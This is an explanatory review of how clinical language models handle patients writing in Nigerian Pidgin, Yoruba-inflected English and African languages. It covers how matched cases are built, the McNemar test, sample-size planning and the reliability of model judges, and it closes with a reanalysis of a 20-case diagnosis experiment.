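# How clinical language models perform when patients write in pidgin, dialect or African languages

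## What do patients speak, and what are clinical models tested on?

A clinical language model is a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue and respond to text) used for medical tasks such as suggesting a diagnosis or answering a health question. Researchers mostly test these models in standard English, the edited English of textbooks and examinations. Many of the people developers hope to serve speak something else. Nigeria has around 220 million inhabitants and over 500 languages, and a patient there may describe an illness in Hausa, Yoruba or Igbo, in an English shaped by one of these, or in Nigerian Pidgin, the English-based language of everyday speech that linguists also call Naija. Researchers have only recently begun to measure whether a model's medical answers change when the same illness is described in these different ways.

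An invented case illustrates the difference. A mother writes in standard English:

> My son is four. He has had a fever since Sunday. He vomited twice this morning, and now he can't drink anything.

In Nigerian Pidgin she might write:

> My boy pikin don reach four years. Im body don dey hot since Sunday. E don vomit two times dis morning, and now e no fit drink anytin.

The clinical facts are identical: a four-year-old boy has been feverish since Sunday, has vomited twice and cannot drink. *Pikin* means "child", and fever is described as a hot body. *Don* before a verb marks something completed and *dey* something still going on, so *don dey hot* means "has been hot". The pronouns *e* and *im* cover both "he" and "she", so only the word *boy* shows the child's sex. *No fit*, meaning "cannot", matters most because World Health Organization guidance treats a small child's inability to drink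 as a danger sign, and a reader who took *fit* in its English sense of "healthy" could miss it.

### Why Nigerian Pidgin is a language

Most of Pidgin's words come from English, so many Nigerians think of it as "Broken English". The linguist Faraclas reports in *Survey chapter: Nigerian Pidgin* that it has no official recognition, no place in schools and no standard spelling. It does have a grammar, whose rules often differ from those of English. An action verb with no marker normally refers to the past, so *a go tawn* means "I went to town". *No* negates a verb, but *neva* replaces *no* and *don* when they would occur together. *Una* means "you" when addressing several people, a distinction standard English doesn't make.

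Some of this matters directly for medicine. *Sik kil mi* looks like a report of a death but means "I am ill". *Sista* means "sister" or "nurse" depending on the tone of the first syllable, which everyday spelling doesn't show. Werna, writing for the British Council, lists "Hunger dey tear my belle" as a way to say one is very hungry, but read word by word it looks like a complaint of tearing abdominal pain.

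A pidgin, in the strict sense, is a contact language without native speakers, which people use because they share no other. A creole is a pidgin that has become established and acquired native speakers. By that test Nigerian Pidgin is at least partly a creole, since families around the southern cities of Warri and Sapele have raised children in it for generations, but its speakers still call it Pidgin. A dialect is a regional or social variety of one language, and Yoruba-inflected English, with grammar and idiom shaped by Yoruba, is a variety of English in this sense. Register means the style that suits a situation: a nurse may write "pyrexia" in the notes and say "fever" to the parent. (Papers on clinical models sometimes use "register" for all of these, Pidgin included, which makes the change of language sound smaller than it is.)

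About half of Nigeria's population speaks Nigerian Pidgin by either of two estimates, though the number of speakers varies with the date of the estimate. Faraclas gives over 75 million, out of a population he puts at 150 million. *Does Generative AI speak Nigerian-Pidgin?* (Adelani, Doğruöz and colleagues, 2024) gives about 120 million first- and second-language speakers out of 220 million.

Some patients speak Pidgin to their doctors. Odebunmi (2013), in *Multiple codes, multiple impressions*, analysed 75 audio recordings from hospitals in south-western Nigeria, where doctors and patients used English, Pidgin and Yoruba, singly or together. In one recording, the doctor opens mostly in English and the patient answers that "this leg dey trouble me". He adds that when he woke up he tried to lift his hand and it *no gree*, literally "did not agree". He is describing sudden weakness in a limb,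 which could be an emergency, in words that a textbook would not use. The doctor eventually switches to Pidgin too but gets a sentence wrong, and Odebunmi supplies the correct form. Such a correction is possible because Pidgin has its own rules and is not merely English with mistakes.

Another patient in the recordings speaks Yoruba but mixes in *kata* (from "catarrh"), "treatment" and "notice". This is code-mixing, the use of two or more languages in one conversation or sentence, which Odebunmi describes as common among both educated and uneducated Nigerians. *The baby dey CHUK CHUK* (2012), an earlier study of 75 hospital conversations in Pidgin, found that doctors and patients used it to convey pain, fear and relief. Pidgin is not used everywhere, though. In a camp for displaced people that Ambi studied between 2021 and 2023, consultations were mainly in Hausa or English, and patients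 had trouble understanding them.

### Two written pidgins, and which one the models know

Two written forms of Pidgin circulate online, which further complicates testing a model "in Pidgin". The BBC has published news since 2017 in West African Pidgin English, a variety aimed at readers from several countries. Wikipedia has had a Naija edition since 2022, whose volunteers try to write as people in their communities speak. Adelani and colleagues compare the two on the sentence "Two persons in the car were injured". The BBC version, "Two pesin in di car dey injured", keeps English word order and most of the English words. The Naija version, "Na wund di two pesin get for di moto", rearranges the sentence and uses *moto* for "car". Educated Nigerians tend to favour the BBC variety, while Naija reaches a larger audience. However, about 160,000 sentences of the BBC variety are available online,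 compared with 25,000 of Naija. Both are low-resource languages, meaning that they have little digital text to train on, however many people speak them.

Adelani and colleagues built a translation test called WARRI to find out which variety the models had learned. A bilingual speaker translated sentences from the Naija Wikipedia into English, and a professional translator then put the English into the BBC's style. This gave 500 test sentences, each in Naija, English and the BBC's style. On a 0-to-1 scale of vocabulary shared with the English, the BBC-style sentences scored 0.80 and the Naija sentences 0.52. Turning the English into Naija also took about two and a half times as many single-character edits as turning it into the BBC's style.

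The team then had OpenAI's GPT-4o and two sizes of Meta's openly available Llama 3.1 translate in each direction, without giving them any examples beforehand. They scored the results with ChrF++, a scale from 0 to 100 based on how many short runs of characters and words a translation shares with a human one.

| Model | BBC style into English | Naija into English | English into BBC style | English into Naija |
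|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.6 | 68.9 | 74.8 | 51.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81.6 | 67.7 | 67.8 | 50.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.5 | 64.5 | 68.5 | 48.0 |

All three did worse on Naija in both directions. Five worked examples raised GPT-4o's score for writing the BBC style by 8.3 points, to 83.1, but raised its score for writing Naija by only 3.0 points, to 54.7.

For a clinic, the columns for translation into English matter more, since they come closest to measuring whether a model understands what a patient has written. GPT-4o's gap there is 14.7 points. Part of it probably arises because the translator produced the BBC-style sentences from the English and so was likely to stay close to it. On a separate set of genuine BBC sentences, GPT-4o scored 78.8, which would shrink the gap to about 10 points, although news and encyclopaedia articles also differ in subject matter. The gap for translation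 into Naija is larger (23.1 points for GPT-4o) and harder to interpret, because Naija has no standard spelling. A model that writes "suppose" where the reference has *sopos* loses points even though any Naija speaker could read the sentence.

So the paper's conclusion that generative AI operates only on the BBC variety is too strong, because GPT-4o could still read Naija, though noticeably less well. The scores also don't measure medical accuracy. Gabriel and Yusuf (2026), in *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, attribute a 36-point drop from standard American English to WARRI, but WARRI contains no such figure, and a test of translation between English and pidgin has no standard English score to compare against.

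The models in WARRI are also old by now. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on 100 questions about population and health statistics in English and four Nigerian languages. On questions about Nigeria, scores were under 3 points lower in Pidgin than in English, and 9 points lower in Yoruba. The models averaged only about 20% on these questions in English, so their scores had little room to fall. On the same questions about Britain and the United States, they got about half right in English, and the published averages imply a drop of around 5 points in Pidgin. Afolabi and colleagues suggest that models can largely interpret Pidgin through English, which would explain why they do better in Pidgin than the small size of its Wikipedia would predict. However, these were short factual questions, and a patient's account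 of an illness gives a model more opportunities for error.

Two contributors to the Naija Wikipedia told the WARRI team that they are allowed to write about sensitive topics, such as health, only by translating directly from a language like English. The most prominent body of written Naija is therefore unlikely to show how Naija speakers themselves talk about being ill.

### Who would type into the model

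*IyàwóBench* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nigeria has roughly 30,000 primary health centres, which are most people's first point of contact with the health system. The person on duty is usually a community health extension worker, who has less training than a doctor and follows standard protocols. There is fewer than one such worker per 5,000 patients. An estimated 20 to 30 percent of consultations are for fever without an obvious cause. The worker has to distinguish malaria that a few days of tablets will cure from meningitis or sepsis, which look much the same at first and can kill without hospital treatment.

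Gabriel and colleagues describe Iyawo, a tool built for this situation, which Gabriel founded. It went into 19 centres in Oyo State, in the Yoruba-speaking south-west, in April 2026, and Gabriel and Yusuf put its reach at 264. The worker uses a cheap Android phone to fill in a form covering age, sex, weight, temperature, pulse, breathing rate, blood pressure, blood oxygen, a checklist of danger signs, the result of a rapid malaria test, pregnancy status, and free-text notes.

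Most of that form is numbers and ticks, which are the same in any language. The patient's own words can appear only in the notes, and the worker may translate them first. A worker who hears *e no fit drink* and ticks the matching danger sign has already interpreted the Pidgin for the model. The model has to interpret Pidgin itself when a worker types the complaint as spoken, or when a patient writes directly to a chatbot. Neither paper reports how often workers translate complaints and how often they type them as spoken, so an experiment that feeds a model pure Pidgin may be harder than practice in a staffed clinic, though it better represents patients writing for themselves.

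The most capable models run in distant data centres, and many health centres lack the reliable internet needed to use them. A small model of around 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted as a model learns) could run on hardware in the building, and much of the research on Pidgin has used models of that size.

### What the models do, and the usual tests

In each medical task, a language model takes in text and produces more text, and the instruction determines which kind. For diagnosis, the instruction asks for the most likely disease. Gabriel and Yusuf, for example, had their models choose between COVID-19, another pneumonia and no disease. Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care, and in *IyàwóBench* the choices are referral within the hour, referral the same day, or treatment on the spot with a review after 24 hours. In question answering, a person asks about a symptom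 or a medicine and the model replies freely. A doctor who misses a phrase can still look at the patient, but a text-only model has only the words.

MedQA, one of the standard tests, consists of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing examinations. In *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) collected 12,723 questions in English from American examinations and practice papers, along with larger sets in Chinese from mainland China and Taiwan. Each English question has four options, one of them correct. In a typical one, a 27-year-old man has pain on urination, and the model must choose the most likely cause (chlamydia) based on his travels, sexual history, vital signs and urine tests. The examiners have already put the patient's account into medical language, writing that he "denies gross hematuria" to mean he has seen no blood in his urine. The best system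 of 2020 got 36.7% of the English questions right, while later models have reached expert level on questions of this kind. Researchers still use the test. *MedMASLab* (2026), a framework for comparing teams of medical AI models, relies mainly on the American part of MedQA.

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, comes closer to what a patient might type. It contains 5,000 simulated conversations between a model and a member of the public or a clinician, and the model being tested has to answer the last message. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped to develop it, and it covers seven themes, with a harder subset of 1,000 conversations. Physicians wrote a separate checklist for each conversation. TechRound reports that there are 48,562 criteria in all, each worth up to 10 points or carrying a penalty, and that another model,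 GPT-4.1, applies them to produce a score between 0 and 1. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* lists accuracy and communication quality among the five categories of criteria. HLTH (2025) describes the physicians as proficient in 49 languages, whereas TechRound says the conversations themselves are in 49 languages. Even if TechRound is right, an overall score combines all of those languages, so a model could do badly in one of them without much effect on the total.

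## How is sensitivity to language variety measured?

Researchers measure sensitivity to language variety with matched cases, which are versions of one clinical case that keep the medical content and change only the language or style. The mother's message about her feverish son, written once in standard English and once in Pidgin, is an example. If a model advises urgent referral for one version and rest at home for the other, the illness can't explain the difference, because it is the same in both. Without matching, if a model gets 80% of cases right in standard English and 70% right in Pidgin, the language may have caused the gap, or the Pidgin cases may have been harder.

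### Building the cases

A matched case needs an answer that clinicians agree on. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) compared English and Hausa questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis, and took the reference answers from Nigeria's national treatment guidelines. For each question, they listed a point a correct answer had to include and statements it must not include, so an answer recommending chloroquine for malaria counted as harmful regardless of the raters' opinions.

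Many clinical questions have no clear correct answer. In *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 36 medical students judged from 800 case texts whether the patient could manage at home, should come in, or needed tests or other resources. The students often disagreed. Without an agreed answer, researchers can still measure whether a model changes its advice between versions of a text, but not whether the change made the advice worse.

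The second version of a question has to keep every clinical fact (age, duration, severity, what the patient does *not* have) and change only one thing about the language, which is hard to do. If the Pidgin version is also vaguer and chattier than the English one, nobody can tell whether Pidgin or vagueness caused an error. *MIRA* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this by varying each feature separately. It presented 60 medically reviewed questions in English and Chinese, in formal and colloquial style, and with more or less medical vocabulary and structure. This gave eight versions of each question, which were combined with three question formats and three framings for a total of 4,320.

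Researchers next check that the new version keeps the original content, usually by back-translation. Someone who has not seen the original translates the new version into English, and a clinician compares the two English texts fact by fact. If *e no fit drink anytin* ("he can't drink anything") is translated back as "he isn't well enough to drink", either the Pidgin is ambiguous or the back-translator made a mistake, and someone has to find out which.

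Back-translation is poor at catching accurate text that no patient would write, because a word-for-word rendering of the English usually translates back perfectly. Other speakers of the variety need to read the text too. Gabriel and colleagues had a fluent speaker write the Hausa questions and kept back-translations, yet their question about a traditional remedy for sickle cell disease used *agbo*, a Yoruba word. Some models' answers showed confusion over the word, so the question is a weaker test of medical judgement. Gabriel and Yusuf, who wrote 20 cases in standard English, Pidgin and Yoruba-inflected English, describe neither back-translation nor review by other speakers.

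The researcher then gives every version to the model with the same instruction and settings. Temperature, the most important setting, controls how randomly the model chooses words. At temperature 0, the model always chooses the most likely next word, so the same text should get the same answer. The Pidgin and Hausa studies both used 0. That isn't always possible. Claude Opus 5 rejects any temperature the user sets, so Afolabi and colleagues left the hosted models in their test at the providers' defaults.

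When a model's output is partly random, some answers will change between two runs of the same text, and a researcher who runs each version once will mistake those changes for an effect of language. Researchers can avoid this by running each version several times (Gourabathina and colleagues did three runs at temperature 0.7) and comparing changes between versions with changes between runs.

Limits on answer length can also distort a comparison. Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 296 questions in English and Igbo in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* GPT-OSS 20B often reached the limit while still reasoning and returned nothing, so 60.5% of its multiple-choice responses were empty and counted as wrong. When it did answer, it was right 97% of the time. If a model reasons at greater length in one language than in another, the limit alone could produce a gap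 between the two languages.

### Where the second version comes from

Native speakers write the most natural versions, but they write slowly, which is one reason the samples are small. Versions written by a single person also reflect that person's habits and region. Afolabi and colleagues had native speakers write the questions in Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba before putting them into English, so any stiffness from translation ended up in the English. Most studies start with English and translate from it, which probably makes the other language look harder than it is.

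Machine translation can produce hundreds of versions in an afternoon. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to translate 453 HealthBench questions about emergencies into Hindi, Telugu, Kannada, Marathi, Punjabi and Nepali, each in its own script and as romanised text (the same language typed in Latin letters). The translator may drop a symptom or write a cleaner language than patients do. GPT-4o was also one of the models tested, and it may handle its own phrasing more easily. The method looks unsafe for Naija for now, because GPT-4o translated into Naija much less well than into the BBC's style in the WARRI test. Its "Pidgin" would probably be too close to English, so the test would understate the drop in performance, unless the translation also lost clinical facts and made the drop look larger.

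A model can also rewrite a text within English. Gourabathina and colleagues used Llama-3-8B, again one of the models they tested, to make patients sound unsure by adding words like "maybe" and "sort of". But adding "maybe" to a report of chest pain makes the symptom less certain, so some of the resulting changes in advice could be reasonable.

In rule-based conversion, a program applies a fixed list of grammatical changes, such as replacing "cannot" with *no fit*. The result is repeatable and rarely loses a fact, but it tends to keep English vocabulary and miss idiom. Rules can also combine to produce errors. A program that turned "has" into *don* and "not" into *no* would render "he has not eaten" with *no don*, where a Pidgin speaker says *neva*. A model might misread such a sentence because of mistakes that real patients wouldn't make.

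Real messages avoid all of these problems, but they have no matched version to compare them with. Khullar and colleagues also tested 3,153 WhatsApp messages from mothers, pregnant women and caregivers. Women who type Hindi in Latin letters may ask about different things from women who use Hindi script, so a difference in scores could come from the questions. The translated HealthBench set was useful because it held the questions constant. Xu and colleagues combined the two approaches in the opposite order, testing models on constructed questions first and then checking whether they ranked the same way on 300 real posts. Neither kind of evidence is enough alone, and for Naija the most defensible matched cases are still those written by native speakers and checked by other native speakers.

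### Accuracy drop, consistency and flip rate

Suppose a test has *N* matched cases. Call *b* the number that the model gets right in standard English and wrong in the other version, and *c* the number that it gets wrong in standard English and right in the other version. Then:

> Accuracy drop = 100 × (b − c) / N, in percentage points
>
> Consistency = 100 × (cases with the same answer to both versions) / N
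>
> Flip rate = 100 − consistency

Cases that the model gets right in both versions, or wrong in both, add nothing to the accuracy drop. Consistency doesn't depend on correctness, so a model that answers "malaria" to every case is perfectly consistent. If a model gives two different wrong answers, the case adds to the flip rate but not to *b* or *c*, so the flip rate can be larger than the accuracy drop but never smaller.

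Two hypothetical models are each tested on 100 matched cases. If a model gets both versions of a case wrong, it gives the same wrong answer to both.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both versions | 70 | 55 |
| Right in standard English only (b) | 10 | 25 |
| Right in Pidgin only (c) | 0 | 15 |
| Wrong in both versions | 20 | 5 |
| Accuracy in standard English | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy in Pidgin | 70% | 70% |
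| Accuracy drop | 10 points | 10 points |
| Consistency | 90% | 60% |
| Flip rate | 10% | 40% |

Model B changes its answer for 40 of every 100 patients when they switch to Pidgin. Of these patients, 25 get a wrong answer in place of a right one and 15 happen to get a right answer in place of a wrong one, so accuracy falls by only 10 points. The models look equally sensitive to Pidgin if only the accuracy drop is measured.

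Papers use these terms differently. Gabriel and Yusuf report consistency as defined here, but Khullar and colleagues use "flip rate" for the share of messages whose label changes when the temperature changes and the text stays the same. That measures how unstable a model is on one text, not how it responds to a change of language.

A triage model can have high accuracy and still make the most serious mistake, which is missing emergencies. If 10 messages in 100 are emergencies, a model that labels every message routine is 90% accurate. Researchers therefore report emergency recall, the share of true emergencies that a model labels as emergencies. In this example, it is zero. They also report weighted F1. The F1 for each label is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of the model's uses of the label that are correct and recall is the share of true cases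 that it finds. Weighted F1 averages these scores by how common each label is, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. Because emergencies are often rare, a model can have a respectable weighted F1 and still have poor emergency recall.

### Could the drop be chance?

The cases that stay right or stay wrong carry no information about which version is harder. McNemar's test therefore uses only *b* and *c*. If the wording made no difference to accuracy, a case that changed would be as likely to go from right to wrong as from wrong to right, like a fair coin landing heads or tails. With *n* = *b* + *c* changed cases, and *m* the smaller of *b* and *c*, the exact test gives the probability of a split at least this lopsided:

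> p = 2 × [C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,m)] / 2ⁿ

C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose *k* cases out of *n*, and p is 1 when *b* equals *c*. For model A, ten cases got worse and none got better, so p = 2 × 1/1,024, or about 0.002. For model B, 25 cases got worse and 15 got better, so p is about 0.15. By the usual threshold of 0.05, the same 10-point drop on the same number of cases is convincing evidence of a real decline for model A but weak evidence for model B.

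Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, give a medical example about the same size as the Pidgin study. Of 21 children tested before and after a stem cell transplant, seven developed over-reactive airways and one lost them. The exact McNemar test gives p = 2 × (1 + 8)/256 = 0.070. They argue that this test is too cautious. Across 9,595 scenarios with no true difference, its false alarm rate never exceeded 3.7%, although the threshold allows 5%. They prefer a "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split (here 8/256) and gives p = 0.039. The mid-p version's false alarm rate never exceeded 5% in the same scenarios. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 review of ways to evaluate clinical AI, also notes that researchers often prefer the mid-p version for small and moderate samples.

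Small tests can detect only large drops in performance. If five cases get worse and none get better, the exact p is 0.0625; with six, it is 0.031. So on 20 matched cases, a drop must be at least 30 points to pass the exact test at the 5% level, or 25 points with the mid-p version. A non-significant result on so few cases doesn't show that the drop is zero, because the test could hardly have detected one.

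Testing many models and languages increases the risk of false positives. Ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one. Gourabathina and colleagues allowed for this by requiring p below 0.01. Uzor and colleagues, who applied McNemar's test to English and Igbo versions of their questions, made no correction and advise caution about their borderline results.

A separate calculation shows how precisely a test has pinned down a single accuracy. The textbook 95% interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is now the share of correct answers and *n* the number of cases. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that it fails on small tests. A model that gets 20 out of 20 right receives an interval of 100% to 100%, as if no further doubt were possible. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval:

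> [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The confidence interval for a score of 20 out of 20 is 84% to 100%, and for 14 out of 20, an accuracy of 70%, it is 48% to 85%. The interval is still wide with 200 cases. In *IyàwóBench*, Gabriel and colleagues report 67.5% for their best model, with an interval from 60.8% to 73.7%.

Wilson intervals are a bad way to judge a drop between matched versions, though, because each interval is calculated from one version alone. Model A's intervals are about 71% to 87% in standard English and 60% to 78% in Pidgin. Because they overlap, a reader might conclude that the model did no worse in Pidgin, even though all ten cases that changed went the same way. Matching makes a fairly small study informative, but only if the researcher reports *b* and *c*.

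It is also easy to overcount the evidence when several models answer the same questions. If five models answer the same 12 questions, they produce 60 answers per language from only 12 questions, and one badly worded question affects all five models. Bowyer and colleagues found that ordinary confidence intervals are too narrow when questions come in related groups.

### How many cases are enough

Before running a test, a researcher can work out how many matched cases it needs. Suppose that 15% of cases really go from right to wrong in Pidgin and 5% go from wrong to right, a true drop of 10 points. The researcher wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance that the test will detect this drop at the 5% level. With p₁ = 0.15 and p₂ = 0.05, the standard formula is:

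> N = [1.96 × √(p₁ + p₂) + 0.84 × √(p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²)]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. Since √0.20 = 0.447 and √0.19 = 0.436, N = (0.877 + 0.366)² / 0.01 ≈ 154.5, which rounds up to 155. *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment*, a study of cancer patients in Nairobi, used the same formula to plan a comparison of two screening tools.

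With 155 cases, the expected result is roughly 23 getting worse and 8 getting better, which gives an exact p-value of about 0.01. With 20 cases, it is three getting worse and one getting better, which gives a p-value of 0.63.

The figure of 155 is approximate. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* notes that published methods give slightly different numbers. The figure is also a little low for the exact test. Fagerland and colleagues found that the exact test typically needed 113 pairs where the approximate test needed 103, and the same ratio raises 155 to about 170.

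The number of cases needed also depends on how often the model's answers flip. About 77 cases are enough to detect a 10-point drop like model A's, where no answers improve. Model B has the same net drop, but 25% of its answers get worse and 15% get better, so detecting it takes about 312 cases. A researcher with no estimate of the flip rate should run a small pilot first or plan for the larger sample.

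### Scoring answers in free text

When a model has to choose from a fixed list of labels, as in Gabriel and Yusuf's test, a program can score its answers. But patients mostly want answers in sentences, which a person has to read. In the Hausa study, two fluent speakers scored all 128 answers without seeing each other's marks, from 2 for a correct answer down to −1 for an actively harmful one. They scored language quality separately, so they could mark an answer as fluent but wrong. Raters should also not see two versions of the same case, since the English answer might influence how they read the other. Gourabathina and colleagues followed this rule.

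The share of answers on which two raters agree is a misleading measure of reliability, because raters who mostly use one label will agree often by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

> κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa can be low even when raters agree on most answers, if they rarely use one of the labels. Suppose two raters each mark 10 answers in 100 as harmful, but only two answers are marked by both. They agree on 84 answers. By chance they would agree on 82 (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82), so kappa is 0.02/0.18, or 0.11. If each marked half the answers as harmful and they still agreed on 84, kappa would be 0.68. This is how the Hausa raters could agree on harm for 82.8% of answers with a kappa of only 0.22, although their kappa for correctness was 0.70. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses on an ordered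 scale, and Fleiss' kappa is used for more than two raters. Among the medical students in *MedPerturb*, Fleiss' kappa was between about 0.2 and 0.4, which shows how much human raters can differ even on English texts.

### When a model does the marking

Fluent speakers with medical knowledge are scarce and expensive, so researchers increasingly use another language model to mark the answers. If that model is weak in the language, it adds errors that don't average out, because they fall mainly on one side of the comparison.

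Suppose a model is right 80% of the time in both English and Hausa. Its judge wrongly passes 5% of bad answers in either language, but recognises 95% of good answers in English and only 80% in Hausa. The measured accuracies will be 77% in English and 65% in Hausa, a 12-point drop even though the true accuracies are equal. A judge can also hide a real drop. Suppose accuracy is 80% in English but 60% in Hausa, and the judge recognises 95% of good answers in both languages but passes 5% of bad answers in English and 40% in Hausa because it misinterprets the Hausa. The measured accuracies will then be 77% and 73%, a drop of 4 points instead of 20.

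Evidence from African languages on how well models grade answers is mixed. Uzor and colleagues compared Gemini 2.0 Flash's ratings of 1,238 answers about Igbo culture with those of an expert Igbo linguist. The two agreed closely on language quality (weighted kappa 0.83) but not on whether the content was true to Igbo culture (kappa below 0.12), where the model gave higher marks. Only one linguist scored the answers, and kappa for content would tend to be low anyway because almost every answer failed. But the model's higher marks are still a warning for medicine, where a wrong answer is more dangerous if it is fluent.

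*AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) found the opposite bias. GPT-5.2 marked language-teaching answers in ten African languages more harshly than native speakers did, and the gap was larger in Yoruba and Zulu than in Amharic or Somali. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), three models judged only whether a response complied with or refused a request for misinformation. They agreed with human annotators more than 85% of the time in most languages, but notably less often in Igbo.

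Repeating the marking does not reveal this kind of error, because a model can make the same mistakes each time. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) had a model mark passages in AI-written stories for five African communities three times. On the Hausa stories, the runs matched each other with an F1 of 0.82, on a scale from 0 to 1, but matched the human annotations with an F1 of only 0.08, or 0.20 when partial overlaps counted. The mismatch was partly due to the task itself, since human annotators also agreed with each other less than the model agreed with itself.

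*M-GATE* (2026) offers the best evidence in favour of model judges. It compared the average score from three models with the average from three people, and found agreement no weaker in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. But the models scored answers about 0.3 points lower than people did on a five-point scale in better-resourced languages, and no lower in low-resource ones. If models mark down English answers by 0.3 points but not Hausa answers, a real drop in quality from English to Hausa will look smaller than it is.

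Researchers often use a model judge without checking its accuracy in the language they are studying. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used model judges in multilingual work or on low-resource languages. The only sub-Saharan African languages in those papers were Maasai, Swahili and Yoruba. Eight papers did not compare the judge with human or reference answers, including one that used three commercial models to score answers in Yoruba. Others checked the judge only in English, where it was least likely to fail.

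The same gap appears in work on health. Xu and colleagues validated their judge on 230 medical answers, with weighted kappas of 0.77 to 0.82 for the measures of missing information and advice, but only in English and Chinese. They left factual accuracy to medically trained people. Afolabi and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 mark answers in Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba without a human check. Its task was easier, since it mostly compared a short figure or name with a known answer. Marking a paragraph of Hausa advice about a child who can't drink is much harder. For answers like that, fluent speakers need to mark a sample in each language, and researchers need to report how often the judge passes bad answers and rejects good ones in each.

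## How much accuracy is lost on Nigerian Pidgin and Yoruba-inflected English?

Only one experiment appears to have compared a model's diagnoses of the same cases in standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. Gabriel and Yusuf published it in May 2026, and it tested two models on 20 cases. Accuracy was lower in Pidgin than in standard English, by 15 percentage points for one model and 30 for the other. In Yoruba-inflected English, the drops were 20 and 10 points, respectively. None of these four drops is statistically significant at the 5% level (exact McNemar test).

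### Twenty cases in three versions

Gabriel and Yusuf wrote 20 short descriptions of patients at a primary health centre, giving symptoms, vital signs and any relevant exposure to infection. The correct diagnosis was COVID-19 in 11 cases, another pneumonia in five, and no disease in four. Each case appeared in standard English, Pidgin and Yoruba-inflected English, making 60 texts. The model had to choose one of the three diagnoses for each text.

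Both models were small enough to run on a laptop. One was Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's general-purpose model. The other was N-ATLaS, a model of the same size that Nigeria's federal government released in September 2025 with the company Awarri Technologies. The temperature was 0. Converted from percentages to cases, the results were:

| Out of 20 cases | Llama 3.1 8B | N-ATLaS |
|---|---|---|
| Right in standard English | 16 (80%) | 17 (85%) |
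| Right in Pidgin | 13 (65%) | 11 (55%) |
| Right in Yoruba-inflected English | 12 (60%) | 15 (75%) |
| Same answer in Pidgin as in standard English | 17 (85%) | 10 (50%) |
| Same answer in Yoruba-inflected English as in standard English | 16 (80%) | 12 (60%) |

These scores look better than they are because 11 of the 20 cases had the same diagnosis, COVID-19. A program that gave that answer every time would get 11 right. N-ATLaS did no better than that in Pidgin, and Llama got only one more case right in Yoruba-inflected English.

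### Working out which answers changed

Gabriel and Yusuf call the drops significant but report no significance test. They also don't report *b* and *c*, the numbers of right answers lost and gained, but readers can calculate both from the reported totals, exactly in three of the four comparisons and almost exactly in the fourth.

Llama changed its answer in three cases when the text was in Pidgin, and it got three fewer cases right. All three changes must therefore have gone from right to wrong, so the number of right-to-wrong changes (*b*) is 3 and the number of wrong-to-right changes (*c*) is 0. The exact test gives p = 2 × 1/8 = 0.25. In Yoruba-inflected English, Llama changed four answers and got four fewer right, so *b* is 4, *c* is 0 and p is 0.125.

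The gains and losses for N-ATLaS are harder to work out. In Pidgin it changed ten answers and got six fewer right, so it lost six more correct answers than it gained. It had only three wrong answers in standard English, so it could gain no more than three. Three gains would require nine losses, or 12 changes in all, which is more than the ten it made, so it gained at most two. Any other changes must have replaced one wrong answer with another, which could happen only in cases that N-ATLaS got wrong in both versions.

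| Right to wrong (b) | Wrong to right (c) | Changes left to explain | Cases wrong in both versions | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 4 | 3 | No |
| 7 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| 8 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Yes |

The evidence for N-ATLaS's drop in Pidgin, the largest drop in the experiment, is weak. If there were seven losses and one gain, p = 2 × (1 + 8)/256, or 0.07. If there were eight losses and two gains, p = 2 × (1 + 10 + 45)/1,024, or 0.11. The less cautious mid-p version of the test gives 0.04 and 0.07, so the drop is significant at the 0.05 level only with the mid-p test and the seven-to-one split. A standard correction for the experiment's four comparisons would require p to be below 0.0125.

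By the same reasoning, N-ATLaS must have corrected all three of its standard English mistakes and made five new ones in Yoruba-inflected English (p = 0.73). Its accuracy fell by only 10 points, but the diagnosis changed for eight of the 20 patients.

The two models' Pidgin results are not independent, so they can't simply be added together. Both models read the same 20 texts, and they are closely related, since N-ATLaS is an adapted Llama 3 model. They may well have trouble with the same phrases. Adding the results would give ten losses and one gain, or 11 losses and two gains, with p around 0.01 or 0.02, but those p-values assume independent results.

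### What 20 cases can and cannot show

The experiment shows that rewording a case can change a small model's diagnosis. Across the two models, 13 answers changed in Pidgin, and these changes are unlikely to be random because the models ran at temperature 0. In one case, Llama correctly found no disease when the description was in standard English, but diagnosed pneumonia when it was in Pidgin or Yoruba-inflected English. A health worker who followed that diagnosis might give antibiotics to someone who didn't need them.

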